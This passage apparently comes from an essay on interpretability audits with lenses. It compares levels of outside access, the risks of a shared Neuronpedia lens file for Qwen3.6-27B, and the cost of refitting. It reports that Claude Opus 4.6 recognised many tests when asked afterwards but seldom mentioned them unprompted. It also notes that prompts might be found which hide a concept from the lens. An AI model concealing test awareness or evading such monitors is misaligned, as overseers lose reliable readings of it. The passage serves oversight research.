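| A page with stored readings | Look for words and layers the paper didn't mention | The choice of prompts |
| A page that reads new prompts | Try their own examples and controls | The model and lens behind the page |
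| A draft for invited reviewers | Raise objections and suggest experiments before publication | The results of experiments the developer runs |
| Access to activations for auditors | Refit the lens and run swaps and controls | For everyone else, the auditors' report |

Anthropic provided prompt sets and invited reviewers. Both are useful, but neither lets outsiders take any readings from Claude. A page that accepts new prompts would be much better than either, because outsiders could test cases where the lens should find nothing. It would also let people search for prompts that hide a concept from the lens, which a developer might not want to make easy. Only auditors with access to the activations could find an error in the fit or the layer numbering.

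Auditors who can only talk to a model can ask it afterwards whether it recognised a test, but the answer doesn't reveal whether it had done so while it was working. Donnelly and colleagues illustrate this limit with Claude. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, while the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Reading the model's activations might show whether it had recognised the test at the time, if the method were reliable and the auditors were allowed to use it.

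### One file behind many studies

*Silent Dissent* and *REVEAL* both report results that use Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen3.6-27B. If the lens's matrices were wrong, the error would affect both studies, and any agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seems. *Silent Dissent* describes refits for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, but not for Qwen3.6-27B.

Random faults in a shared lens would mostly weaken real effects, much as the base-model lens did on Gemma. A systematic bias is worse because it can push every study in the same direction. If the lens favours English words, for example, ten teams could independently conclude that a model thinks in English.

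Sharing a lens doesn't make errors more common on average. Suppose 5 per cent of fits have a serious fault and ten teams each need a lens. If every team fits its own, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one study is wrong, but almost no chance that all ten are. If they share one file, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten are wrong, and otherwise none are. The average is half a study either way. Any of the ten teams might notice a fault in the shared file, but only if they test it instead of assuming that someone else has.

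Published results would be hard to correct after a faulty lens is replaced. The hub doesn't track downloads of some lenses, including Neuronpedia's. When papers also leave out the revision they used, nobody can tell which results came from the faulty version and which from its replacement.

Fitting a second lens as a check takes fairly little compute. Nanda's group got useful readings on this same model from 25 prompts, which would take perhaps ten GPU-hours, judging by He and colleagues' figures for a smaller model. A team could keep the downloaded lens for its main results and repeat the most important readings with the one it fitted.
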